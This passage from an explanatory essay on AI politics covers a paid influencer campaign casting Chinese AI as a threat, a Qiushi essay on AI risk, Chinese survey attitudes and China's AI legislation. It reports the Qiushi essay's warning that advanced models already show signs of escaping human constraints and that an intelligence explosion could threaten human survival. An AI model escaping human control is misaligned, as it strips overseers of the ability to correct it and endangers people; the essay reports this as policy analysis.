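Some groups did try to change opinions about AI itself. Build American AI reportedly paid influencers to praise American AI and warn about China's, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which cites Wired. The industry's supporters were therefore also using fear, but of a rival country. Trump made the same argument about China both when he called the risks a hoax and when he accepted guardrails. Although he didn't need influencers to suggest that argument, the campaign may have reinforced it among voters.

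### A warning in Qiushi

China has no competitive elections in which voters could punish an official over AI, so messages have to reach the government another way. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

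The Party controls Qiushi and uses it to explain its thinking to officials, so an essay there is more likely to follow a debate among leaders than to start one. Readers in Europe or America would therefore be misled if they took the essay for a Chinese version of the open letters of 2023, which put pressure on governments from outside. The essay could also be aimed at foreign governments, because a country that wants a say in global rules has reason to show that it takes the danger seriously.

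Public demand doesn't explain the essay very well either. Among the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, China had some of the highest support for regulating AI, but Chinese respondents' preference for safety over innovation was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.072). They also preferred national rules to international ones. Some may have given the answers they thought the authorities would like, so the survey may not show what policies they actually want.

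On November 3 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The State Council, China's cabinet, had already put a draft AI law in its legislative plan for 2023, and binding rules for public chatbots took effect that August. So the Qiushi essay can't have given the government the idea of regulating AI, but it may influence how much of the new law deals with losing control of AI.
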